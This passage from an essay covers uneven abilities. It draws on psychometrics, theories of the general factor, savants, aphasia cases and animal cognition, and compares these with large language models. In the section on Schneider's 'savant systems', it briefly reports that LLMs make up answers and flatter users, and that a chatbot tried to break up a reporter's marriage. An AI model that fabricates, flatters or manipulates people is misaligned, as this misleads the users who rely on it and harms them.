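Now compare two scores of the same person. The common part is identical in both and cancels out when we subtract one from the other, so all the unevenness in the person's profile comes from the specific parts. These have a standard deviation of √(1 − r), which is therefore the typical within-person scatter. (This is the earlier formula for the variance within a person without its factor of 1 − 1/N, which disappears when one divides by N − 1 instead of N, as statisticians usually do.)

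The expected gap between someone's best and worst scores can be calculated from the scatter and the number of tests. O'Reilly's *Table of Control Chart Constants* gives the expected range of ten independent draws from a normal distribution as 3.078 standard deviations, so the expected gap across ten tests is 3.078 × √(1 − r) standard deviations.

| Correlation between tests | Within-person scatter (SD) | Expected gap, best to worst of ten (SD) |
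|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.4 |

With r = 0.3, a person's best and worst scores are 2.6 standard deviations apart on average, or 39 points on an IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. One person's scores on two different tests differ by an average of 0.94 standard deviations, only about a sixth less than the average difference of 1.13 between two strangers' scores on the same test.

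A high common part raises a person's expected score on every test but doesn't make their scores even. Someone whose c is 2 is in the top 2.3 per cent of the population. With r = 0.3, their expected score on each test is 1.1, but they still have a 9.5 per cent chance of scoring below the population average on any given test. Over ten tests, the chance of at least one below-average score is 63 per cent.

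### Measured scatter

Buczylowska and Petermann (2018), in *Intraindividual Variability in Executive Function Performance in Healthy Adults*, measured the gap between each person's best and worst scores in 444 people aged 18 to 99. They took six tests of executive functions, the abilities people use to plan and to control their own thinking. The tests included mazes, sorting into categories and listing words that begin with a given letter. The gaps ranged from 0.47 to 5.20 standard deviations. For six tests that correlate at 0.3, the formula gives an expected gap of 2.1 standard deviations. The largest gap was about two and a half times that, even though psychologists usually treat executive function as a single domain.

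A second data set allows a closer check of the formula. *Intraindividual Variability across Neuropsychological Tests* reports the scatter over 15 test scores in older adults from a study of risk factors for Alzheimer's disease. After adjustment for age, the average within-person standard deviation was 0.87, close to the 0.84 expected with r = 0.3. But the within-person standard deviations themselves had a standard deviation of 0.42 across participants, whereas chance alone would produce only about 0.16 if everybody's specific parts had the same spread. Some of these people were evidently far more uneven than others. The formula also predicts the average variance, which gives extra weight to the most uneven people. Here that average is 0.93, the value the formula would give if the tests correlated at only 0.07. Some participants may have been in the early stages of cognitive decline, which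 could explain part of the extra scatter.

This unevenness matters to clinicians because they look for unusually low scores as signs of brain damage. When Robert Heaton and colleagues compiled norms in 2004 from 1,189 neurologically normal adults who had taken at least 25 tests, 87 per cent had one or more scores over a standard deviation below average, even after adjustment for age, sex, race and education. About a third had five or more such scores, and 28 per cent had at least one score over two standard deviations below average. *Intraindividual neuropsychological test variability in healthy individuals with high average intelligence* also found "abnormal" scores in a group of 46 well-educated people, as expected from the calculation for someone with a high common part.

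The positive manifold concentrates these low scores in fewer people, so someone with one low score is more likely to have another. John Crawford and colleagues showed this in 2007 by simulating a million people with the correlations found among the four index scores of a standard adult intelligence test. They counted a score as low if it was in the bottom 5 per cent. If the four scores were independent, 18.5 per cent of people would have at least one low score and 1.4 per cent would have two or more. With the real correlations, the figures were 13.2 and 4.6 per cent.

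Such simulations have matched real people's results fairly closely. In a sample of 327 healthy adults from Baltimore and Hartford, researchers tested 18 simulated predictions of how many people would have two or more low scores on batteries of 10, 25 and 43 measures. All but two of the predictions were within four percentage points of the observed figure, and those two were too high. One of them, for the 25-measure battery, predicted that 62 per cent of people would have at least two scores more than one standard deviation below average, but only 55 per cent did.

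Part of the positive manifold in this sample comes from differences between people other than g. The average correlation between the measures was 0.35, but it fell to 0.16 once the researchers had adjusted the scores for age, sex, race, education and estimated IQ. Part of that fall is inevitable, since adjusting for IQ removes much of g. But age also raises the correlations, because the sample runs from 18 to 92 and older people tend to be generally slower and more forgetful. Age raises correlations among children too, since a ten-year-old outdoes a five-year-old at nearly everything. Karpathy may partly have had this in mind in 2024 when he described human abilities as highly correlated "from birth to adulthood", but it doesn't imply that adults of the same age have even profiles.

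People's abilities also tend to be uneven in a typical way, with moderate strengths and weaknesses spread fairly symmetrically around their own average. *Within-Person Test Score Distributions* (2023) examined this spread in 327 healthy adults, using 30 measures. A single extreme strength or weakness would make a person's profile strongly skewed, but none of the 327 profiles was abnormally skewed. No more than 5 per cent had unusually heavy tails, meaning more extreme scores than a normal distribution would produce. The extreme strengths of savants do not fit this pattern, and presumably neither does a model that fails a question hardly any adult would fail.

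Some of this scatter is temporary. The psychologist Timothy Salthouse gave people 16 common cognitive tests three times over two weeks, and one person's scores on the same test varied as much between sessions as scores did between age groups (University of Virginia, *Cognitive Scores Vary as Much within Test Takers as Between Age Groups*). So when someone takes ten tests once, a few good and bad moments will look like strengths and weaknesses. Suppose such fluctuations make up 15 per cent of the variance of each test and r is 0.3. The lasting specific part then has a variance of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.74, and the expected gap across ten tests falls from 2.6 to 2.3. People would therefore still be clearly uneven after enough repeat testing to average out these fluctuations.

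How scatter changes with age is less clear. Buczylowska and Petermann found that it fell moderately, and they suggest that abilities become less distinct in old age. In 2003, David Schretlen and colleagues had found that it rose, using a broader set of tests. Scatter may simply change differently with age on narrow and broad batteries.

Group averages hide most of this unevenness. *What Lies Behind Diagnostic Labels?*, a study of university students with specific learning disorders, found no systematic difference between verbal and non-verbal reasoning across the group. Yet individual students had gaps of up to 50 points between index scores, more than three standard deviations. The students who were stronger in verbal reasoning roughly offset those who were stronger in non-verbal reasoning. This isn't a healthy sample, but opposite differences can cancel out in the average of any group.

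### Why the tests correlate

Spearman proposed that the positive manifold arises because one common cause contributes to every test. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* points out that this turns a statistical summary of differences between people into a general ability inside each person that drives their performance. The step is controversial because a factor can summarise the differences in a population without corresponding to any single thing in its members. For example, more expensive cars tend to have better brakes, seats and engines, so a factor analyst could extract a "general quality" factor from their test results, but no component of a car corresponds to that factor.

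If Spearman was right about people, a machine with more of the same resource should do better in every domain, though specific parts could still make its performance uneven. It is unclear what that resource would be in a machine. Researchers have proposed mental speed, but a pocket calculator performs elementary operations far faster than any brain, and that speed doesn't make it better at conversation. An engineer might suggest the size of a network or the computing power used to train it, but the human data don't show whether either would play the role of g.

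The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise without a general cause. If the mind has 1,000 small processes whose strengths vary independently from person to person, and each test adds up the strengths of 300 picked at random, any two tests will share about 90 processes, so their correlation will be about 90/300, or 0.3. If one test uses a fraction p of all the processes and another uses a fraction q, the expected correlation is √p × √q. This is a product of two loadings, as in the table for vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and pitch. A factor analyst would therefore find a clear general factor even though the correlations have no general cause.

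*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* notes that, on this account, the positive manifold is essentially an artefact of measurement. It would disappear if psychologists could build tests that each measured a single attribute, which seems impossible. The idea has been revived several times, and the paper calls it unjustly neglected.

On Thomson's account, we should expect a machine's abilities to rise together where its tasks use the same components. We can't find out where that is by looking at human correlations. People have roughly the same design, so two tasks that overlap in one brain will overlap in most others, but a machine may divide the work differently. If a model does arithmetic by writing and running a short program but answers questions about people's feelings from patterns in text, the two tasks may have little in common for the model even if they have a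 lot in common for us.

Both of these accounts treat abilities as given. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated as they develop, because each helps the others to grow. A child with a larger vocabulary reads more easily, for instance, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. They call this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other. In a simple version, each ability stops growing when it reaches its own limit K plus a fraction m of the other abilities. For two abilities x₁ and x₂,

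x₁ = K₁ + m x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m x₁.

If the limits K₁ and K₂ are independent and have equal variance, solving these equations gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²). When m is 0.15, the correlation is 0.29, so modest mutual help can produce correlations of the size found in test batteries. When ten abilities all help one another, an m of 0.06 is enough, because the small contributions add up.

Under mutualism, how even a machine's abilities are depends on its training. If learning to program also improves a model's planning and its ability to infer what others think, its abilities should rise together even though no general faculty exists. If there is little transfer, each ability will stop near a limit set by its own data and rewards. Training for one task can also damage another, in which case m is negative and the same equations produce a negative correlation (−0.29 for m = −0.15). Machines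 could therefore show a trade-off between abilities while people show a positive manifold, even if both developed according to the same rule.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, modifies Thomson's idea. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, it holds that a test item usually requires several processes, some domain-specific and others general, but that no single process is necessary for every item on every test. The general processes are mostly executive ones, such as keeping attention on a goal or holding information in working memory. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, the main difference is that Thomson let tests sample all processes equally, while in process overlap theory they draw on general processes much more often than on specific ones. The theory uses this to explain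 why tests in distant domains still correlate. That work prefers process overlap theory partly because it is simpler and partly because it is better for equity in testing, though only simplicity bears on whether the theory is true.

*In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes how processes combine in the theory. A strong process can make up for a weak one within the same specific domain, but one general process can't make up for another, so a weak general process acts as a bottleneck. If a task needs three general processes that succeed independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, it succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Making one of the strong processes perfect raises this only to 27 per cent, while bringing the weak one up to 0.9 raises it to 73 per cent.

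A machine built this way could have extensive knowledge and still fail at simple tasks that needed an executive process it lacked. This explanation can be tested, because the failures should appear in every domain that relies on the missing process. If a model gives the car-wash answer because it loses track of the goal, it should make similar mistakes in programming tasks where the goal is equally easy to lose. If it doesn't, the fault is probably more specific.

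We can't tell from the size of g which of these explanations is right, because all four can produce the same table of correlations. To separate them, researchers would have to change something and observe the effects. Improving one small process should help only the tests that use it if Thomson is right, but could eventually help many others if van der Maas is right and the person is still developing. Only Spearman's explanation would make it natural to expect a general factor in any intelligent system, and only if we assume the system has a counterpart to the human cause. Researchers have looked for such factors in animals and across AI models, but the answer there may differ from the one in people.

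### Gardner's separate intelligences

The American psychologist Howard Gardner, the best-known opponent of g, argued in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several relatively independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic (skill in using the body), interpersonal and intrapersonal (understanding oneself). To decide which abilities to include, he asked whether brain damage can destroy an ability while sparing others, whether prodigies and savants excel in it alone, and whether it has its own core operations, course of development and plausible evolutionary history. He did not derive the list from test scores.

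Psychometricians reply that separate intelligences should be largely uncorrelated, but that the easiest ones to test, linguistic, logical and spatial, are positively correlated. Tests of these three make up much of an ordinary intelligence battery and are part of the positive manifold. Hierarchical models also allow for distinct verbal and visual abilities, so the dispute with Gardner is over whether those abilities are independent.

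Gardner's evidence from brain damage doesn't establish that abilities are uncorrelated, because an ability can be separable in one person and still correlate with other abilities across a population. For example, arm strength correlates with leg strength because some people exercise more or have larger frames, but a broken leg doesn't weaken the arms.

Gardner's better argument is that most of the tests use words, symbols and short, artificial problems, so a person who is good at that kind of exercise has an advantage on all of them, whatever they are supposed to measure. This is close to Thomson's account, with handling the test format as one of the shared processes. It may well explain some of the correlation, but it less easily explains the results from Spearman's village children, who only had to say which of two notes was higher or which of two weights was heavier. Gardner's claim that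 intelligences are separate is also harder to assess for bodily skill and self-understanding. Standard batteries hardly test these, so the positive manifold gives no direct reason to think that a good dancer will be good at algebra.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, like other writers who cite Gardner for the claim that human skills correlate poorly, need to explain the positive manifold. Even if abilities correlate at only r = 0.3, two rankings of the population that average separate sets of five abilities will correlate at 0.68, and with ten abilities in each set the figure is 0.81. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could reply that a ranking which fits people this well still loses most of the detail in each person's profile, and the scatter in healthy adults' scores supports this. They could also stop relying on Gardner, since correlations among people needn't hold among machines.

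## Case reports of isolated abilities and deficits

A single case can sometimes show whether one ability requires another, which correlations across a population can't. If someone can do A but not B, then A does not require B, at least in that person at that time.

A patient who keeps ability A but loses ability B doesn't show that B can exist without A, since B may simply be harder. Suppose both abilities draw on the same mental resource, and A needs 30 units of it while B needs 70. An injury that leaves a patient with 50 units will spare A and destroy B. No amount of the resource allows B without A, so a second patient who loses A but keeps B rules this explanation out. Neuropsychologists call such a pair of cases a double dissociation, and it shows that neither ability requires the other. The two may still have a lot in common. If A needs components X and Y while B needs X and Z, losing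 Y destroys only A and losing Z destroys only B.

### Savant skills

In *Savant Syndrome*, the psychiatrist Darold Treffert (2013) describes savants, people with a developmental disability or brain injury who have "islands of genius". Most have a single skill, usually in music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics or mechanical and spatial work. These skills range from "splinter skills", such as memorising bus timetables, to abilities that would make anyone a prodigy, which very few savants have. Most savants have an IQ between 50 and 70, though some score 125 or higher.

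Treffert reports a 1987 experiment by Beate Hermelin, Neil O'Connor and a colleague, who gave five tests of musical inventiveness to five musical savants and to six other children with two years of musical training. The savants did better, though their average IQ was 59, so musical invention doesn't require an ordinary IQ score. Treffert concludes that there must be multiple intelligences. But his evidence, like Gardner's from brain damage, shows only that a person can be strong in one ability and weak in others, which can happen even if the abilities are correlated across people.

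Estimates of how common savant skills are depend on who makes the judgement. Treffert put the rate at about one in ten autistic people and one in 1,400 people with other disabilities of the brain. Howlin, Goode and colleagues (2009), in *Savant skills in autism*, relied on parents' reports about 137 autistic people with an average age of 24 and found a rate above one in ten. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring the familial role of social responsiveness differences*, compared 712 autistic children who had at least one reported savant skill (26 per cent of the sample) with 2,032 who had none. According to Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children*, a 2023 study of schoolchildren counted exceptional skills more broadly, including relative strengths. Parents identified at least one in 53 per cent of the children, teachers in 21 per cent and a psychologist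 in 29 per cent. Presumably parents compare a skill with the child's other abilities, while teachers compare it with the rest of the class.

Christopher is one of the best-described savants. Smith and Tsimpli (1991), in *Linguistic modularity*, reported that he could translate from any of 15 or 16 languages into English at about the speed of reading aloud. He lived in an institution because he could not look after himself, and he had great difficulty doing up a button. *The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues, gives his test scores on the usual IQ scale, where the average is 100. At 13 he scored 89 on the verbal part of a Wechsler intelligence test and 42 on the performance part, which uses puzzles and pictures. On Raven's matrices, a test of completing visual patterns, he scored 75 at 14 and 76 at 32. Even his verbal score was below average, so a psychologist would not have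 guessed his gift for languages from these scores alone.

Christopher's gift for languages is also uneven. *The Signs of a Savant* reports in a later chapter that he mastered word forms in his second languages, but his syntax stopped improving. Researchers also taught him British Sign Language, which requires hand-eye coordination and a sense of space, both of which are weak in him. According to *Language against the odds* (2002), he gained a working knowledge of it, partly by finding ways around his difficulties. He was better at using space for grammar than for showing where things are.

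Thousands of hours of practice explain part of what savants can do. In calendar calculation, for instance, people can pick up the rules from examples. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so a date moves forward one weekday each year, or two if 29 February falls in between. 31 July 1914 was a Friday, so 31 July 1915 was a Saturday. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered* describes calendar calculators who absorb such regularities from a limited number of calendars without following an explicit procedure. Because the skill can be learned, Hughes, Ward and colleagues (2018), in *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, could study it as a new skill for autistic savants, other autistic adults and typical adults. Treffert thinks that some savants know things they never learned, and he attributes this to "genetic memory", with calendar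 calculation as a leading example. But the Gregorian calendar dates from 1582, much too recently for anyone to have inherited its rules.

Some cases seem to support the trade-off claim, that strength in one domain reduces strength in another. Nadia, who drew with remarkable realism as a small child, lost the ability while receiving intensive language help at school. Twelve people with frontotemporal dementia developed artistic or musical skills as the disease progressed. Treffert says that most people who acquire savant skills after brain damage or disease lose some other ability, but that a few lose nothing. He regards Nadia as an exception, because in his experience training a savant's talent also improves language and social skills. He gives no figures for this clinical impression, but if it is right, the typical savant improves in several domains together.

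### Language, arithmetic and memory

The evidence for arithmetic without grammar comes from fuller testing. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. All had extensive left-hemisphere damage and had been stable for some time. In one task, the men had to match a sentence such as "The man killed the lion" to one of two pictures, which differed only in who killed whom. The arithmetic tests included a parallel task, with pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59. They also included expressions with brackets, such as 36 ÷ (3 × 2).

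| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences, out of 100 (chance is 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Written sentences, out of 100 (chance is 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Subtraction in either order, out of 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order, out of 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Expressions with brackets, out of 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The men scored lower on problems with brackets, but only seven of their 52 mistakes came from ignoring the brackets and working from left to right. That mistake would give 24 instead of 6 for 36 ÷ (3 × 2). They also didn't seem to be calculating in words. S.A. matched spoken numbers up to 20 to the written words only 43 per cent of the time, yet he understood and wrote digits perfectly.

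Varley and colleagues leave open whether language and arithmetic have separate mechanisms for handling structure or share one that can still process digits after losing access to words. S.O. had also kept some grammar, since he correctly judged whether 35 of 40 written sentences were grammatical. The men had learned arithmetic long before they lost their language, so a child might still need grammar to acquire a skill that an adult can keep without it.

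These men are not typical of people with aphasia. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that roughly 30 per cent of stroke survivors have difficulties with numbers, and that the worst difficulties accompany global aphasia, the most severe kind. However, a stroke can damage two neighbouring systems at once, so two deficits occurring together are weaker evidence that the abilities depend on each other than a clean dissociation is that they are independent. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* describes 14 people with a progressive form of aphasia who were worse with numbers than healthy people, especially at calculation. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for language performance, so poor language doesn't fully explain it.

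In 1991, Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described a patient with the opposite pattern, who did normally on questions of meaning unrelated to numbers but could not reason about any number above four.

Christopher seems to provide half of another double dissociation, between grammar and understanding false beliefs. An earlier patient of Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal had lost grammar but understood that someone who had not looked inside a familiar container would expect to find its usual contents. Christopher has a good command of grammar but fails the Sally-Anne test, which requires him to see that Sally will look for a marble where she left it, because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. But he sometimes passes a container test like the one the aphasic patient passed, which weakens the evidence for his half of the dissociation.

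In a 2024 review, Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson used cases of aphasia to argue that language is mainly a tool for communication and that people can reason without it. They also relied on brain imaging showing that healthy people's language areas respond little to many kinds of reasoning. The cases are needed as well because a brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it.

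Cases of developmental amnesia show that a child can acquire a vocabulary and a stock of facts despite very poor memory for the events of daily life. In 1997, Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people with early damage, in one case from around birth, to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The brain uses this structure to form new memories. The three could not reliably recall what had happened that day or find their way around familiar places. Yet all of them learned to read and write in mainstream schools, and their language and factual knowledge were in the low-average to average range.

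The damage spared part of the hippocampus, and a young brain can reorganise so that healthy tissue takes over work it would not normally do. The three patients are therefore a poor guide to which parts of an ordinary brain support language. These limits matter less to the question of whether language requires a good memory for events, because the patients learned to speak and read without one.

### Williams syndrome

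People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition in which a small stretch of chromosome 7 is missing, often talk fluently and with feeling but find it very hard to copy a simple pattern of blocks. In the 1980s and 1990s, many researchers took this as evidence that language could develop normally despite a low IQ. *Williams Syndrome and the Brain*, by Howard Lenhoff, Ursula Bellugi and two colleagues, introduced the condition to Scientific American readers in December 1997.

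Later research contradicted the early claim that language is intact in Williams syndrome. Children with the syndrome usually start to talk late, and their grammar is generally closer to the level their non-verbal ability would predict than to that of other children their age, though vocabulary is a relative strength. The early studies had often compared people with Williams syndrome to people with Down syndrome, who tend to have particular trouble with grammar, and this made the Williams group's language look better than it was.

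The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith and her colleagues also found that the profile changes with age. Infants with Williams syndrome were good at telling small quantities apart, but adults with the condition were poor with numbers. An adult's strengths and weaknesses therefore don't show which abilities the missing genes left unaffected from the start. The gap between language and spatial construction is real, but Williams syndrome is no longer an example of normal language alongside low general ability.

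### What rarity shows

Researchers write case reports about patients who surprise them, so a collection of these reports can't show how uneven people's abilities usually are. But the rarity of extreme gaps is evidence about typical development. Christopher's verbal and performance scores were 47 points apart. If the two scores correlate at 0.6 in the population, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.4), or 0.89, in z-score units, and a gap at least that large, in either direction, should occur in about one person in 2,200. If the scores were uncorrelated, it would occur in one person in 37.

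The rarity of savants is harder to interpret, because the definition combines two rare things. Suppose one person in 100 has a serious disability and one in 10,000 has a prodigious skill. If the two were unrelated, only one person in a million would have both. To show that development couples abilities, researchers would have to find that prodigious skill is less common among disabled people than among everybody else. Autism may even make some skills more likely, since Treffert's rate of savant skills among autistic people is about 140 times his rate among people with other disabilities.

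### Schneider's "savant systems"

In *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) calls LLMs "savant systems" because they combine capabilities that are extreme by human standards with significant deficits. They can write ten pages in seconds, and GPT-4 scored in the 99th percentile on the verbal part of an American university entrance test. But they make up answers, flatter users by agreeing with them and reproduce biases in their training data. Some have behaved erratically, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 when it tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

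Schneider uses the savant comparison to challenge the idea that AI must match a normal person before it can surpass people. An LLM that overcame all its deficits would still be far better than a person at some things, and its developers would have to "dumb it down" to make it humanlike. So there may never be a stage at which AI has roughly our abilities, just as a savant's strengths and weaknesses don't add up to an average person. Savants and LLMs also seem alike in memory. Treffert says that every savant skill comes with a massive memory, and several of Schneider's examples of superhuman performance involve recalling or producing text at great speed.

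The comparison doesn't hold for breadth, because a typical savant has one outstanding skill alongside broad disability, while an LLM handles many subjects and fails in scattered places. Schneider herself calls LLMs general intelligences because they combine material across topics and respond flexibly to new situations. Unlike S.A.'s loss of grammar, most of the deficits she lists aren't missing abilities. A model can invent a source or flatter a user on any subject, so these faults don't show which abilities can exist without which others. The car-wash answer is closer to a missing ability, but a model that gives it may reason correctly about a similar errand.

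Savants are also unusual among people, whereas Schneider considers the deficits she describes characteristic of LLMs as a class. Christopher is interesting because most people who speak many languages can also button a shirt. There is no typical LLM with more even abilities to compare with the savant-like ones, so we cannot use the frequency of savants among people to estimate how often machines will be uneven.

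John Langdon Down coined "idiot savant" in 1887, when, according to Treffert, "idiot" was a medical term for someone with an IQ below 25. "Savant syndrome" replaced it a century later. Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that many autistic people still find the concept deeply problematic because of the stereotype that autistic people are savants. Most are not savants, and some highly intelligent autistic people have no significant cognitive deficit to contrast with a talent. The music scholar Joseph Straus objects to treating savantism as a medical condition in which a superhuman skill accompanies an unfortunate disability. He sees it as part of normal human variation, in which particular interests and skills can lead to extraordinary abilities. Schneider could drop the word "savant" without weakening her argument, which depends only on the claim that an AI system can be far above people in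 some respects and below them in others.

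## Animal studies: specialised feats and general factors

Savants are rare among people, but an ability that looks as extraordinary to us can be normal for another species. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crows that lives in the mountains of western North America, buries pine seeds in autumn and lives on them through winter and spring. Tomback, writing in the journal The Condor, estimated that one bird makes about 7,700 caches of whitebark pine seeds a year, with an average of 4.4 seeds in each. That is roughly 34,000 seeds, up to three times what the bird needs for spring and summer, so it can forget many caches and still have enough food. Even if it needs only a third of the caches, it has to find over 2,500.

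Comparing species raises the same two questions as comparing people: whether a species can be outstanding in one domain and ordinary in others, and whether species (or individual animals) that do well in one domain tend to do well in the rest.

### Food-caching birds

Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, compared nutcrackers with several jays that also cache pine seeds around the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona. Nutcrackers live highest on the mountain, where there is little else to eat in winter. They carry up to 95 seeds at a time in a pouch under the tongue, travel as far as 22 kilometres, and bury some seeds above the tree line, where they can't reach them for eight to ten months. Pinyon jays also depend heavily on pine seeds, which can make up 70 to 90 per cent of an adult's winter diet. Western scrub jays and Mexican jays live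 lower down, where winters are milder, and eat a wider range of food. They carry only three to five seeds per trip, usually no more than a kilometre.

Balda and Kamil predicted from this that nutcrackers and pinyon jays would have better spatial memory than the other two species. They tested nutcrackers, pinyon jays and scrub jays indoors, because an observer in the wild seldom knows which bird made a cache or whether disturbed soil revealed it. The birds hid seeds in a room with 180 holes in the floor, of which they could use 90 in one condition and only 15 in the other. The experimenters swept away all signs of digging and let the birds back in after seven days. They measured accuracy as the proportion of probed holes that contained a seed. The birds beat chance in 40 of 42 trials, but nutcrackers and pinyon jays were significantly more accurate than scrub jays in both conditions.

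A bird can do well on this test without remembering every location. The pinyon jays put their caches close together, 0.81 metres apart on average compared with 1.22 for nutcrackers and 1.5 for scrub jays, so after finding one seed they could have dug nearby to find more. In *Performance of Four Seed-Caching Corvid Species in the Radial-Arm Maze Analog*, Kamil, Balda and Olson (1994) ruled this out by choosing the holes themselves. They tested six birds of each species, now including Mexican jays. In each session, a bird first emptied four holes. Five minutes later it was given eight open holes, the four it had emptied and four new ones with food. A bird that guessed would get half of its first four choices right on average. All four species started at about the same level. Over 60 sessions the nutcrackers and pinyon jays pulled ahead, and by the end nutcrackers were significantly more accurate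 than scrub jays or Mexican jays. Pinyon jays fell in between, and their lead over scrub jays was not significant.

The results for longer delays are puzzling, because a bird that leaves seeds in the ground for months should have its biggest advantage after a long delay. When Kamil and colleagues varied the delay at random, the species differed after 5 and 60 minutes but not after 180 or 300. After 24 hours, all four species were close to guessing. The nutcrackers scored 54.2 per cent in the second half of that experiment, which was significantly above chance, but this was one of eight such comparisons. If every bird were guessing, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one comparison would look significant.

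Kamil and colleagues suggest that nutcrackers and pinyon jays take in locations better but forget them faster. They also cite an earlier experiment by Olson in which birds pecked at lights in a small chamber, and nutcrackers beat scrub jays only when the delays were long. The room may mainly test how well a bird takes in locations, and the chamber how well it retains them. If so, even "spatial memory" is too broad a domain, and two species can differ more in one part of it than in another.

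### Ayumu's memory for numerals

The best-known claim that an animal outdoes people at a mental task comes from Kyoto University. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes six chimpanzees, three mothers and their young, who had learned to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared briefly in scattered positions before white squares covered them, and the subject had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing among the 120 possible orders succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. The shortest display lasted 210 milliseconds, which is too short for the subject to look around the screen.

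Inoue and Matsuzawa compared nine university students with the best young chimpanzee, Ayumu, and his mother Ai. At 210 milliseconds, Ayumu got about 79 per cent of trials right, while Ai and the students scored between 20 and 40 per cent. The students did worse the shorter the display, but Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. (Working memory holds information for a few seconds while one uses it.)

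But Ayumu had far more practice than the students. He had already learned an easier version of the task, and he did ten 50-trial sessions of the test itself, while each student did one. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Cook and Wilson (2010) gave two students 15,000 trials over about 15 weeks, always with five digits, and the students finished training with scores of 100 and 98 per cent. They had trained with displays of 650 milliseconds, but they also did substantially better than Ayumu at 210 milliseconds. Their scores fell to 77 and 81.5 per cent when a pattern covered the digits, perhaps because the pattern interfered with a visual image that had outlasted the display. By then the original claim had spread widely, and Collins, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, corrected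 his own 2012 blog post, which had said that the chimpanzee won.

It is still unclear how people and chimpanzees compare with more than five numerals. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, cite reports of chimpanzees getting 80 per cent right with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. They put a version of the task online as a game, and about 170 people played. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players came within 5 per cent of Ayumu's score. This somewhat overstates human ability, because Roberts and Quillinan had selected players who did well with five numerals, and the game's numerals always ran from 1 upwards without gaps. With nine numerals, the best player got only 18 per cent right over 174 trials. But half the players completed 24 trials or fewer, so, as in the original study, people had less practice than the chimpanzees. Settling the question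 would require training people on eight numerals for as long as Cook and Wilson trained their participants on five.

Matsuzawa explained the supposed difference by a trade-off. He suggested that people link a numeral to its meaning, and that these links are useful for language but make the task harder by burdening working memory. Roberts and Quillinan tested this by replacing the numerals with colours, arrows and arbitrary shapes, which should have removed the burden. Players instead got about 10 per cent fewer symbols right. The new symbols were also less familiar, so the result doesn't refute the idea, but it doesn't support the claim that people gave up visual memory for language.

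If chimpanzees are better with eight numerals, the skill is probably a narrow one. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022), in *On the working memory of humans and great apes*, reviewed a range of experiments and put the capacity of chimpanzee working memory at 2 ± 1 items, against a traditional figure of 7 ± 2 for people. They consider it comparable to that of a four- or five-year-old child. Their figure for chimpanzees began as an inference from how the animals crack nuts, and it may be too low, since some zoo chimpanzees searching containers for food remembered at least their last four choices. *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) also reports that chimpanzees were worse than people at imitation and at matching information across the senses.

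### Apes and children on one battery

Most comparisons between species use one task at a time, so they can't show how a species' abilities vary across domains. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. Half of it concerned the physical world, and included keeping track of a reward as containers moved, choosing the larger of two amounts and working out which tool would reach some food. The other half was social, and included copying a solution somebody had demonstrated, following another's gaze and working out what a person was trying to do.

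The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did far better than both ape species. Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that people simply have more general intelligence, since that should have put the children ahead on the physical tasks too. They proposed that people evolved special skills for learning from others, and that these skills let children acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

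On this account, the children's profile at two and a half is temporary. A child who learns well from others will later learn to count, measure and use complicated tools, and will outperform chimpanzees on physical problems too. The proposal resembles Han van der Maas's mutualism, in which one ability helps others grow, and it explains how a difference in one domain could become a difference in nearly all of them.

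The social tasks may also have favoured the children because a human gave the demonstrations and cues, so only the apes had to read a member of another species. The physical tasks depended much less on the experimenter's species. Part of the gap may therefore come from the design, though it is hard to say how much without a version in which chimpanzees demonstrate to both groups.

### Correlations across primate species

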